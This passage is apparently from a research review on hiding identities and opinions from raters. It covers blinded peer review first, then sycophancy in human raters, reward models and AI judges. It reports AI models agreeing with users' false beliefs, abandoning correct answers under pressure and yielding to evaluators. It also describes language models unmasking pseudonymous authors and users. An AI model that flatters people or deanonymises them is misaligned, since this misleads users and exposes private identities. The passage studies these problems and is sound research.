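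A straight-line model could miss an advantage that only the most famous authors receive, so the researchers also divided each year's papers into thirds by prestige. Scores in the top third fell significantly between 2017 and 2018, while the changes in the other two thirds were not significant. Between 2018 and 2019, when names were hidden in both years, scores did not change significantly in any third. Sun and colleagues conclude that blinding removed an advantage for prestigious authors without helping anyone else.

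That fits the results at Cosyne and the NIH, but the test is weaker than it looks. A statistically significant fall in one group and an insignificant fall in another don't show that the two falls differ. The straight-line model implies that 2018 scores dropped by about 0.28 points in the middle of the top third and 0.22 points in the middle of the bottom third. Most of the loss at the top may therefore have been a general drop in scores that year.

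Acceptances hardly changed. The researchers suggest that many of the affected papers were good enough to be accepted without a premium, since about half of all submissions counted as accepted under their definition, which included workshop invitations.

They also looked at the rejected papers. If blind reviewers judge better, they should reject fewer good papers. The papers ICLR rejected in 2018 did receive significantly fewer citations in their first two years than those it rejected in 2017, although reviewers had ranked the two groups similarly within their own years.

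The researchers couldn't also test whether accepted papers gained citations, because authors had changed when they put their papers online. The share of papers that first appeared online after ICLR's decision rose from 12.3% in 2017 to 54.9% in 2018. Acceptance brings a paper attention, and a paper that appears afterwards has that advantage from its first day.

The same shift complicates the result for rejected papers. The difference in citations was especially clear for 2018 rejections that had stayed offline until the decision, and Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers judge better when a paper is truly anonymous. But authors who post early may be more confident in their work or have more followers, and authors may promote a paper less just after it is rejected. The researchers themselves mention that blind reviewers may be harsher on novel work, which other scientists are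 slow to cite, and that the new rule may have changed who submitted.

ICLR made another change in 2020, replacing the ten-point scale with four scores. The most prestigious papers' advantage in acceptance over the least prestigious then fell from about 30 percentage points to 18. The new scale may have given reviewers less room to express a slight preference for a famous name, or reviewers may have reserved tens on the old scale for well-known authors. In Information Matters, Sun calls the new scale about four times as effective as blinding. That ratio compares a 12-point change with a 3-point one, and the difference between them is smaller than its standard error.

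### The dispute over *Behavioral Ecology*

The journal *Behavioral Ecology* began hiding authors' names in 2001. In *Double-blind review favours increased representation of female authors*, Budden, Tregenza and colleagues (2008) counted male and female first authors in that journal and five similar ones, over the four years before 2001 and the four years after it. They inferred sex from first names. The table gives women's share of first authorships, calculated from their counts. The totals include authors whose sex they couldn't determine.

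| Journal | 1997–2000 | 2002–2005 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Behavioral Ecology* (names hidden from 2001) | 23.7% | 31.6% | +7.9 |
| *Behavioral Ecology and Sociobiology* | 25.1% | 26.3% | +1.3 |
| *Animal Behaviour* | 27.4% | 31.6% | +4.2 |
| *Biological Conservation* | 13.8% | 20.6% | +6.8 |
| *Journal of Biogeography* | 14.4% | 16.5% | +2.0 |
| *Landscape Ecology* | 19.5% | 23.4% | +3.9 |

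Budden and colleagues relied mainly on the first two rows. The two journals cover nearly the same subject, and only the one that hid names had a significant rise, which they thought "strongly suggests" that the policy was responsible. But they tested each journal separately, as Sun and colleagues later did with their thirds. When the two journals are compared directly, the rise at *Behavioral Ecology* is 6.6 points larger than the rise at the other journal, with a standard error of about 4.1. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

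Women's share of published papers rose at all six journals. It rose almost as much at *Biological Conservation*, which did not use double-blind review, as at *Behavioral Ecology*. Budden and colleagues attributed the rise at *Biological Conservation* to more submissions from women, based on what someone they consulted about the journal told them. A count of published papers can't rule out the same explanation for *Behavioral Ecology*.

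Two groups of critics reanalysed the data and replied that women's authorship had been rising steadily everywhere, whatever the type of review, according to *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* (Cox and Montgomerie, 2019). One of the critics plotted the figures for a blog post, *Gender Differences* (Occam's Typewriter, 2008), and saw "no change, just a constant upward trend". The original team disputed the reanalysis but admitted that its own analysis was open to different interpretations, according to the science blog Sandwalk (2008).

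Cox and Montgomerie then examined 4,865 papers from 2010 to 2018. Women held about 38% of all authorships at *Behavioral Ecology* and 39% at *Behavioral Ecology and Sociobiology*, which still showed reviewers the authors' names. Over those years, women's share stayed flat at the first journal and grew at the second. They concluded that double-blind review no longer benefits women at these journals.

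Like the first study, theirs is limited because it covers only published papers, and it includes only one journal that hid names. If more women sent their work to the other journal, a real benefit from blinding could fail to show up in the totals. The study also can't show what happened in 2001. The original claim was too strong for its data, but neither the reanalysis nor the newer figures show that the policy had no effect.

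### When authors choose

Enforcing author anonymity takes work. The publisher IOP found that about half the manuscripts sent to journals where it required anonymity still contained identifying details, and estimated that full enforcement would take editors 1,878 hours a year. For most of its journals, it chose to encourage anonymity without checking manuscripts for it.

Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023) studied the result in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*. Their data cover 156,015 submissions to 57 physical-science journals between January 2018 and February 2022. Forty-nine of the journals adopted the policy, in batches, between November 2020 and December 2021. The study's main strength is this staggered timing, which let the researchers compare changes at journals that had just switched with changes over the same months at journals that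 hadn't. This comparison removes any trend common to all the journals. Neither ICLR's records nor *Behavioral Ecology*'s allow a comparison this good.

Authors anonymised 22% of the papers they submitted under the new policy. Among lead authors with more than 100 citations, whom the study calls high-prestige, 19% did so. After adjusting for journal, country and other factors, their odds of doing so were 31% lower than those of authors with no citations. Women's odds were about 20% higher than men's. Uptake was above 30% in environmental and engineering journals but below 10% in theoretical ones.

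Self-interest explains these choices only in part. Authors in the United States and Germany, who probably gain most from being identified, were more likely to hide their names than authors in China and India. Smirnova and colleagues think many authors misjudge how reviewers see them, or don't expect bias at all.

The next table gives the policy's estimated effects in percentage points. The last column estimates the effect of anonymity on authors who chose it because of the policy, assuming the policy affected outcomes only by leading authors to choose anonymity.

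| Lead author's citations | Positive first review | Acceptance after review | Acceptance, for those who hid their names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4 | +5.6 | +19 |
| 1 to 100 | −1.8 | −4.6 | −15 |
| Over 100 | −1.0 (not significant) | −2.2 (not significant) | −9 (not significant) |

Editors see authors' names under either system, so the policy shouldn't affect which papers they reject without review. The researchers found no significant effect there, which supports their findings. They also found no sign that the policy changed who submitted papers or who agreed to review them.

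The effects are still surprisingly large. At Cosyne and the NIH, hiding names mostly lowered the scores of favoured groups, but in this study the least-cited authors gained, and their gain of 19 points is large given that journals accept about 60% of reviewed papers. Oddly, authors in the middle also lost more than those at the top, though the estimate for the top group is imprecise. The researchers could match only 54% of lead authors to citation records, and they dropped 6,390 papers that were still under review when the data ended. Most of those papers probably came in after the policy began, so the later results over-represent papers that got quick decisions. The study is good evidence that optional anonymity can narrow the prestige gap, but the exact figures may be unreliable.

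### What choosing anonymity reveals

When anonymity is optional, reviewers can take an author's choice to be anonymous as a cue. Juries get no such cue from an audition screen, because it hides every player.

Suppose reviewers rate authors' reputations as 3, 2 or 1, with equal numbers of authors at each level. If everyone is anonymous, reviewers will assume an average reputation of 2, so authors with a reputation of 3 can do better by giving their names. The average among those still anonymous is then 1.5, so authors with a reputation of 2 also do better by giving theirs. Only authors with a reputation of 1 are left, and reviewers can infer their reputation from the missing name. Smirnova and colleagues call this the full-disclosure principle, and if it operated fully, optional anonymity would protect nobody.

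Smirnova and colleagues report that when 25 of Nature's journals let authors choose whether to be anonymous, 4% of those from the most prestigious institutions chose anonymity, compared with 8% from the middle group and 13% from the least prestigious. If each group had submitted the same number of papers, just over half of the anonymous ones would have come from the least prestigious institutions and only 16% from the most prestigious, so a reviewer could reasonably take anonymity as a sign of low status.

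At IOP the signal was much weaker. About 28% of the lead authors whom the researchers could match had more than 100 citations. At the study's rates of uptake, such authors would have written roughly 24% of the anonymous papers and 29% of the named ones, so a reviewer would learn very little from a missing name. The policy seems to have worked partly because many well-known authors chose anonymity against their own interest. *Can offering choice to researchers reduce researcher bias?* (Holst, 2022) mentions a Nobel laureate, Novoselov, who submitted anonymously to an IOP journal. Authors like him make anonymity safer for everyone else. Smirnova and colleagues worry that famous authors could stop submitting anonymously if results like theirs are publicized.

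Because of this self-selection, the raw acceptance rates of anonymous papers are nearly useless as evidence about blinding. Nature's journals accepted 25% of the papers whose authors chose anonymity and 44% of the others. *Physicists cozy up to double-blind peer review* (Singh Chawla, 2017) reported a similar pattern in an early IOP pilot at two journals, with higher rejection rates for authors who opted in. These differences could mean that blind reviewers are stricter, that the authors who wanted anonymity had weaker papers, or that reviewers held the choice against them.

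Even if an author's choice signals nothing to reviewers, optional anonymity leaves out the people whose names bias reviewers most. A researcher writing for LSE (2023) argues for compulsory anonymity on these grounds, noting that authors from high-income countries benefit from being identified and so are less likely to hide their names. Smirnova and colleagues agree that compulsory anonymity would probably achieve more, but they find the voluntary policy attractive because it costs almost nothing.

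### How often reviewers guess

Even compulsory anonymity fails if reviewers can tell who wrote a paper. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, measured how well reviewers could identify authors at three computer science conferences in 2016. Reviewers were asked on the review form whether they thought they knew any of the authors and, if so, to name one. A guess counted as correct if it matched at least one author.

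| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1,029 | 636 | 1,154 |
| Reviews with a guess | 14% | 30% | 26% |
| Guesses that were correct | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Reviews with a correct guess | 10% | 26% | 19% |
| Papers with at least one correct guess | 25% | 50% | 44% |

Both sides of the argument over blind review can cite these results. Between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess of an author's identity, which Le Goues and colleagues consider fairly effective anonymity. But each paper had at least three reviewers, and at two of the conferences, about half the papers had at least one reviewer who identified an author.

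Correct guesses were concentrated in certain papers. If they had been spread at random, about 62% of OOPSLA papers and 57% of PLDI papers would have had at least one. At PLDI, 13% of the papers attracted 40% of the guesses. Anonymising a few papers better could therefore prevent many correct guesses, though not all. ASE reviewers most often said that they had guessed from the topic (75 responses). Another 31 cited an obvious slip, such as a reference to the authors' earlier work or code, and 21 had already reviewed or read a draft.

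Reviewers who called themselves experts guessed more often than others but were generally no more accurate. The high success rates also apply only to reviewers who chose to guess. In older studies cited by Budden and colleagues, researchers encouraged reviewers to guess, and the reviewers were right only 25% to 42% of the time.

The question was optional, so some reviewers may have had a suspicion but not reported it. The researchers had all helped to run these conferences and favoured double-blind review. Reviewers could also be biased without knowing a name if they recognised that a paper probably came from a rich, well-known laboratory.

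A wrong guess could bias a reviewer too. PLDI accepted 22% of the papers with a correct guess, 25% of those with only wrong guesses and 7% of those with none. Since acceptance rates were similar for right and wrong guesses, knowing the true author can't explain the difference. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers associate good papers with well-known researchers, and so are more willing to guess when they like a paper. Or a paper's chances may improve when a reviewer believes, rightly or wrongly, that someone famous wrote it. At ASE, guessing had no connection with acceptance.

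*Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics (2024)* reports that one critic calls double-blind review "review theater", a show of fairness that replaces harder reforms such as choosing reviewers who resemble the people submitting. The guessing rates don't support such a harsh verdict, because most reviewers at these conferences either didn't know who the authors were or didn't say.

### Preprints and language models

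A preprint is a version of a paper that its authors post online before a journal or conference accepts it, so anyone who searches for the title can find out who wrote it. ICLR allowed preprints even after it began hiding names, and about 45% of the papers in the 2018 data had appeared online before the decision, down from 88% in 2017. The drop suggests that many authors waited to protect their anonymity. Those who still posted early may have been the ones with the most to gain from being recognized, in which case preprints work much like optional anonymity.

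In 2020, Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that papers with popular preprints were more likely to be accepted, and that less confident reviewers were especially likely to favour well-known authors. This is a correlation, and good papers would attract both readers and high scores even if no reviewer recognised the authors.

Language models may now make it easier to identify authors who have posted nothing. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) gave two open-weight models only a paper's title and abstract and a list of five possible authors, one of whom had written it. When the other four worked on similar topics, the better model ranked the real author first 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. When the other four came from unrelated fields, it did so 69% of the time, so much of its success came from matching the paper's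 subject to the author's field. The other model's success rate among similar researchers fell from 40% to 37% when the study used a different method to find them.

Gloire and Mitra emphasise that people did far worse than the models. Twenty graduate researchers judged five papers each and put the real author first only 11% of the time and last 39% of the time, when chance would give 20% for each. Something in the materials or the scoring probably worked against them. For example, they may have given no credit to names they had never heard of. Random guessing is a safer baseline than these results, and the models' advantage over it is real but moderate.

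The models chose from five names that included the right one, which made their task easier than a reviewer's. When Gloire and Mitra asked them to name authors without a list, the answers were too inconsistent to analyse. The multiple-choice task was still harder than a reviewer's in other ways, because the models are small and old by current standards, had no internet access, and never saw the full paper or its references.

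A system that can search does much better, at least with other kinds of text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which models pick out identifying details from someone's pseudonymous posts, search for people who match, and reason about the best candidates. In the most favourable test, it found 68% of the people it was looking for, and 90% of its identifications were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that level of precision. An agent with internet access also identified users of the discussion site Hacker News, a job that would take a human investigator hours. Research papers differ from years of personal posts, but their authors usually have a public record of similar work that a search could find.

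For a human reviewer, this mainly makes cheating easier. A reviewer who doesn't want to know the author can still choose not to ask. An AI model doing the review may not have that choice, and some AI judges can recognise their own writing.

### Bias in what stays visible

Reviewers can also treat groups differently when no identities leak, because groups may write differently. In *Is Blinded Review Enough?* (2019), Julian Kolev, Yuly Fuentes-Medel and Fiona Murray studied research proposals submitted to the Gates Foundation between 2008 and 2017. Reviewers did not see the applicants' names, yet they gave women significantly lower scores. The reviewers' characteristics, the proposals' topics and the applicants' earlier records did not explain the gap.

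The gap between men and women was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the wording of the titles and descriptions. Reviewers preferred broad words, which are common in proposals on many topics. Men used more of these, while women used more narrow words specific to a topic.

The broad language that reviewers rewarded did not predict better results later. Women whose proposals succeeded increased their scientific output more than successful men did. Reviewers seem to have rewarded a style that revealed little about the work, and hiding the applicants' names could not prevent this.

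The study can't fully separate style from substance, since a proposal with narrower words may also describe a narrower project. It also can't rule out that reviewers sensed from the wording that a woman had written a proposal and marked her down for it. If they did, accounting for the wording would also make the gap disappear. Rewriting every proposal in a uniform style would remove both the style and the clue to the author's gender, while telling reviewers to ignore broad language would help only if they had been rewarding the language itself.

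## Whether human and model raters are swayed by opinions and names

Hiding a user's opinion from a rater can help only if seeing it changes the rating. Some researchers have looked for this effect in existing human ratings. Others have shown a model the same text with different opinions or names attached. Researchers have found biases with both methods, but they disagree about how large the biases are and whether the biases explain why chatbots flatter users.

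### Human choices that favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined how Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between answers in 15,000 pairs. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. It correctly predicted the choice in 71.3% of new pairs, roughly matching a large reward model trained on the same data.

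All else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

The analysis doesn't separate agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. GPT-4's truthfulness labels are also noisy, like the blind scores in the peer-review test that Stelmakh and colleagues criticised. Therefore, if users were usually right, some of the reward for truth could look like a preference for agreement. These crowdworkers also wrote the messages themselves, so the beliefs they rewarded were often their own.

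Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with raters who were not the user. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and an answer that explained the mistake. Five people judged each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was one that Anthropic's Claude 2 model rated as believable.

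Claude 2's reward model had a similar weakness. For the most believable misconceptions, it scored an answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it preferred agreement to a bare correction 95% of the time, but this is weaker evidence that it favored flattery. The researchers had selected each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare correction gave no details, so the reward model may have been rewarding detail.

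The crowdworkers in this experiment had no personal stake in the user's belief. They probably made mistakes because they could not tell a true answer from a persuasive false one, and hiding the user's belief would not have given them the facts they lacked.

### Reward models and AI judges

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested flattery directly, using 100 generated queries that each express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A language model rewrote an answer to each query to make it flattering, then rewrote the result to remove the flattery. Comparing the two rewrites reduces the chance that a judge is reacting to the rewriting itself.

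Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the flattering version about half the time. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, preferred it at a similar or slightly lower rate. But the models disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the pairs, while two judges choosing at random would disagree on 50%.

Three commercial models acting as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time. Human raters preferred it about 50% of the time, so replacing them with AI judges would have made the bias worse on these queries. The human raters showed no overall preference for flattery, but the flattery may have been too obvious to please them. One sample answer begins, "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

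Every judge in that study saw the user's opinion. *One Bias After Another* (2026) comes closer to a test of blinding, because it measures how often a reward model that initially favours the correct answer switches to a wrong one when the user suggests it. Across five reward models and four sets of questions, the rate ranged from 12% to 87%. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of the reward model Skywork-Qwen switched on 60% of school mathematics questions and 35% of general exam questions, while the 8-billion-parameter version switched on 25% and 22%. Adding any sentence to a prompt might reverse some close decisions, so these rates may overstate deference to the user, but a judge that can solve the problem itself does not need to see the user's guess.

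### Names on papers judged by language models

Language models show status bias when they review papers, as human reviewers did in the peer-review trials. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They combined 40 invented author names with four universities, two elite and two less prestigious, and ran each combination 50 times. The model had no internet access but could at first name who had really written six of the ten papers, so the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

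The model recommended rejection 0.5 percentage points more often when the author came from a less prestigious university. Howell and colleagues describe this as a rise from 6.7% to 7.2%, but 6.7% was the rejection rate for papers with no author named. Naming an author lowered the average to 5.0%. The half-point gap therefore implies rates of about 4.75% for elite universities and 5.25% for the others, so the model recommended rejecting both groups less often than anonymous papers. The author's gender and race had little effect on average.

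The study produced more than 400,000 outputs, but all came from one model and only ten papers. The rejection penalty appeared mainly in the biological sciences, which supplied three of those papers.

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR, attributing each paper in turn to eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities, although most comparisons ended in a tie. Among papers that ICLR had accepted, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the version attributed to the higher-ranked university above the other in 25% of comparisons and below it in 7%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%. The effect of gender varied from model to model.

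The ties partly result from rounding. A model assigns a probability to each possible rating, and averaging the ratings, weighted by those probabilities, gives a finer score. With whole-number ratings, the model Ministral 8B favoured the higher-ranked university in 4% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 1.5%. With the finer scores, the figures were 69% and 27%. These figures count even a difference of a hundredth of a point, so the preference may be tiny. A conference that collects whole-number ratings might never notice it, but a reward model's scores are not rounded, and training can exploit small differences.

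Newer models still respond to names. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon four of his own texts to mark out of ten. The filename suggested a human author, an AI author or no particular author. On average, naming an AI changed the mark by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points, and the direction varied between models. The effects on some individual texts were larger. Gemini gave an exam answer 0.24 points more when the filename named "Chen" than when it named "Sergey", but gave a book extract 0.35 points less.

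In a second experiment with 90 AI-written texts, all three models gave slightly lower marks when the filename named an AI instead of a person. About four-fifths of the filename's effect on Claude's marks varied from text to text, as did more than a third of its effect on the other two models' marks. Subtracting the average effect of a name would therefore leave much of the bias in place.

In Popov's first experiment, texts with a human name scored higher than texts with no name, as they did in the study by Howell and colleagues. Raters may therefore treat a missing name as a cue, much as reviewers can draw conclusions when an author chooses to be anonymous. Removing names from every text would at least treat all the texts alike.

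### How a small tilt reaches the policy

Shapira and colleagues work out when training strengthens a small bias in the ratings. Suppose that when a user holds a false belief, raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects them 55 times in 100. Suppose also that raters find all agreeing answers equally attractive, and all corrections equally attractive. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model will score agreement higher by the logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β), where β is the strength of training.

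| Strength of training (β) | Agreement, starting from 50% | Agreement, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 6% |
| 5 | 73% | 13% |
| 10 | 88% | 28% |

With a β of 1, a policy that starts at 50% matches the raters' preference. With stronger training it far exceeds that preference, because training maximizes the score rather than reproducing the mix of answers that raters chose.

In reality, some agreeing answers score better than others, and so do some corrections. The general result is:

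Change in the probability of agreement = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / M

Here p is the probability that the model agreed with the false belief before this training. M₁ is the average of e^(βs) over its agreeing answers, where s is an answer's score. M₀ is the same average over its corrections, and M is the average over all its answers. Agreement increases exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If training is weak, this means that agreeing answers have a higher average score than corrections. If training is strong, a few very high-scoring answers can dominate the averages and reverse the result. If the model never agreed with the false belief before training, p is zero and training can't increase it.

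Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still train the model to correct people more often, so counting their preferences is not enough to predict the effect of training. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is superb. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons. But the difference in average scores between agreeing answers and corrections depends on the average log-odds of choosing agreement, which is about −0.09, so weak training makes corrections more common.

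Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions to which they had added a user's wrong suggestion. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score and less common on the others.

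The difference in scores therefore predicted the direction of the change. But the reward models gave the correction the higher score on most questions, so choosing answers by score often reduced sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed effects. When they used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes during its actual training. The theory also assumes unlimited ratings and a perfectly optimised policy, which no developer has.

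Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, provide more direct evidence that models pick up a judge's bias in training. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge reward flattery. For each value, Claude wrote one set of grading instructions emphasising it and another emphasising its opposite. The researchers trained a small Llama model separately with a judge using each set. After 1,000 steps, the models whose judges emphasised the values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap had been only 0.3 points after ten steps, and by the end it was in the same direction for all 20 values. For 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions, so the effect depends on what the judge's instructions reward.

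### Whether preference data are to blame

Training on preferences can make a chatbot sycophantic, but it may not be the main reason chatbots are sycophantic. Before this training, developers usually put a model through instruction tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy before and after both stages in three families of open models. They tested how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, sides with the user's opinions, or gives advice that protects the user's self-image. The table gives the scores as percentages.

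| Test and model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| Correct answers, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Correct answers, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Advice, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
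| Advice, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Advice, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in another four. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of only 0.3 points. By contrast, scores on the opinion and advice tests had already risen by 8 to 35 points by the end of instruction tuning. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points on the opinion test for OLMo 3, came in a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check, so human preferences can't explain it directly.

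These results conflict with the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, but they are compatible with the theory of Shapira and colleagues, in which preference training can either increase or decrease sycophancy. The theory also says that training changes little when a model already agrees almost always. After instruction tuning, SmolLM3 sided with users' opinions 92% of the time. With p as the rate of agreement, p(1 − p) is about 0.07 for SmolLM3, compared with 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time. This comparison is rough because the formula applies to each prompt separately.

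Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each model and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. In all three families, the answers chosen in the preference data produced it more strongly than the rejected ones, so these data rewarded sycophancy to some extent. But the instruction-tuning data produced it at similar average levels and had 7 to 43 times as many examples.

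Many of those instruction-tuning examples were written by other AI models that had already gone through preference training, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. Biased human ratings could have taught an earlier chatbot to flatter, and its answers could then have passed the habit to the new model before its own preference training began. The study shows that the preference stage had little effect on these three fairly small models, but it can't rule out human preferences as an original cause.

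Bhattacharjee and colleagues also question the preference-data explanation. They ask whether raters reward agreement when the user is wrong. They used an AI grader to classify users' claims and measure how agreeable each answer was. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| User's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
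|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena is a website where the public votes on answers, and Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and appears mostly where agreement is appropriate. That describes Community Alignment reasonably well, but not Chatbot Arena, where the margin for invalid moral claims is the largest in the table. Some categories may contain only a little over 100 comparisons, so the exact figures are uncertain.

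"Weak" is also misleading when it comes to training. Excluding ties, Anthropic's crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's voters both chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, a stronger tilt than the 55% in the worked example. However, these figures do not control for the answers' other qualities, and they include many cases in which the user was right.

Sharma and colleagues studied the same Anthropic data and found an effect of similar size, so the disagreement there is mainly about what the measurement means. They counted any agreement with the user, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. The data also matter, since Community Alignment's raters showed almost no preference for agreement. Yang and colleagues studied a different question, how much one stage of training adds to the sycophancy already present. Their answer may depend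 on the models, because developers who use different example answers could get a different result. Sharma and colleagues had also noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began.

Part of the difference between datasets may come from who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings will be more sycophantic when raters judge answers to their own messages, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. Anthropic's crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's voters both rated answers to their own messages, and both datasets had large margins. But the three datasets also differ in their instructions, topics and answers, so comparing them can't test the conjecture. A better test would be to have the same answers rated by both the people who wrote the messages and independent raters, but nobody seems to have done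 this.

Chatbots can also become more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a message and found that inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Better ratings might make models less sensitive to such profiles, but the increase in this experiment came from adding the profile to the prompt.

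### What raters and routine checks miss

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that asking raters to explain their choices would not reveal these biases well. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then justified their choices. On 200 occasions, the page asking for a justification presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to report the switch 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

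The raters' original choices may still have been meaningful. They no longer had the two answers side by side, some may have noticed the switch but not bothered to object, and some gave written reasons that fitted their original choice. But if people will defend a choice they didn't make, a developer can't learn much by asking them whether the user's opinion influenced their actual choices.

Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI judges. Nine almost always detected when a message misreported their choice, but some relied on their own written reasoning. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 give its choice without reasoning, the share of false reports it accepted rose from 1.5% to 52%. The judges had more trouble resisting pressure. When a message correctly described a judge's choice but pushed it to change that choice, the typical judge gave in 91% of the time. An AI judge can be sycophantic towards the person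 running the evaluation as well as the user whose message it is judging.

A common check on a reward model is its accuracy, meaning how often it agrees with human choices it was not trained on. Wu tested this check by deliberately reversing some of the human choices used to train reward models. Reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. For the smaller of two reward models, reversing about 16% halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. A developer who watched only accuracy could miss much of the damage. These reversals were mostly random, but raters' preference for answers that agree with them is systematic. It would probably appear in the test choices too, so a reward model could score well by learning it.

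Another common safeguard is to collect several ratings of each answer and check whether the raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that this fails when working conditions affect many raters in the same way. For example, people who have spent weeks reading distressing material might all start to favour more comforting answers, and averaging their ratings would preserve that shift. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and there are no data from raters.

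The same statistical point applies when raters share a preference for agreement. If each rater independently has a 55% chance of choosing the agreeing answer, a majority of five will choose it 59% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 84% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, any two raters will make the same choice 82% of the time, which could look like evidence of careful work. Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling more people's preferences to reduce sycophancy. Pooling helps where most raters prefer the correction, but it makes the result worse where most prefer the agreeing answer.

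## Tests of hiding or removing the cue in AI rating

Collecting more ratings can't remove a preference for agreement that most raters share, but hiding the user's opinion from the raters might. In a direct test, one group of raters would compare answers to messages in which users state an opinion, and another group would compare the same answers with the opinion deleted or made neutral. The researchers would then train a policy on each set of ratings. No published study appears to have done all of this with human or AI raters. The nearest studies hide the opinion at another stage, hide a different cue, or leave the opinion visible and try to reduce its influence.

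### Hiding the user's opinion

For reward models, *One Bias After Another* comes closest to a direct test by comparing their choices with and without a user's suggestion. Hiding the suggestion keeps wrong ones from overturning right answers, but it also keeps right ones from correcting mistakes. On general exam questions, wrong suggestions overturned the right answers of one reward model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, 50% of the time, and right suggestions corrected its wrong answers 83% of the time.

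These two rates show how reliable users have to be before their opinions are worth seeing. Suppose the reward model alone gets a share a of the questions right, and users get a share u right, independently of the reward model. Showing the suggestion then raises accuracy when

0.83 × u(1 − a) > 0.50 × a(1 − u)

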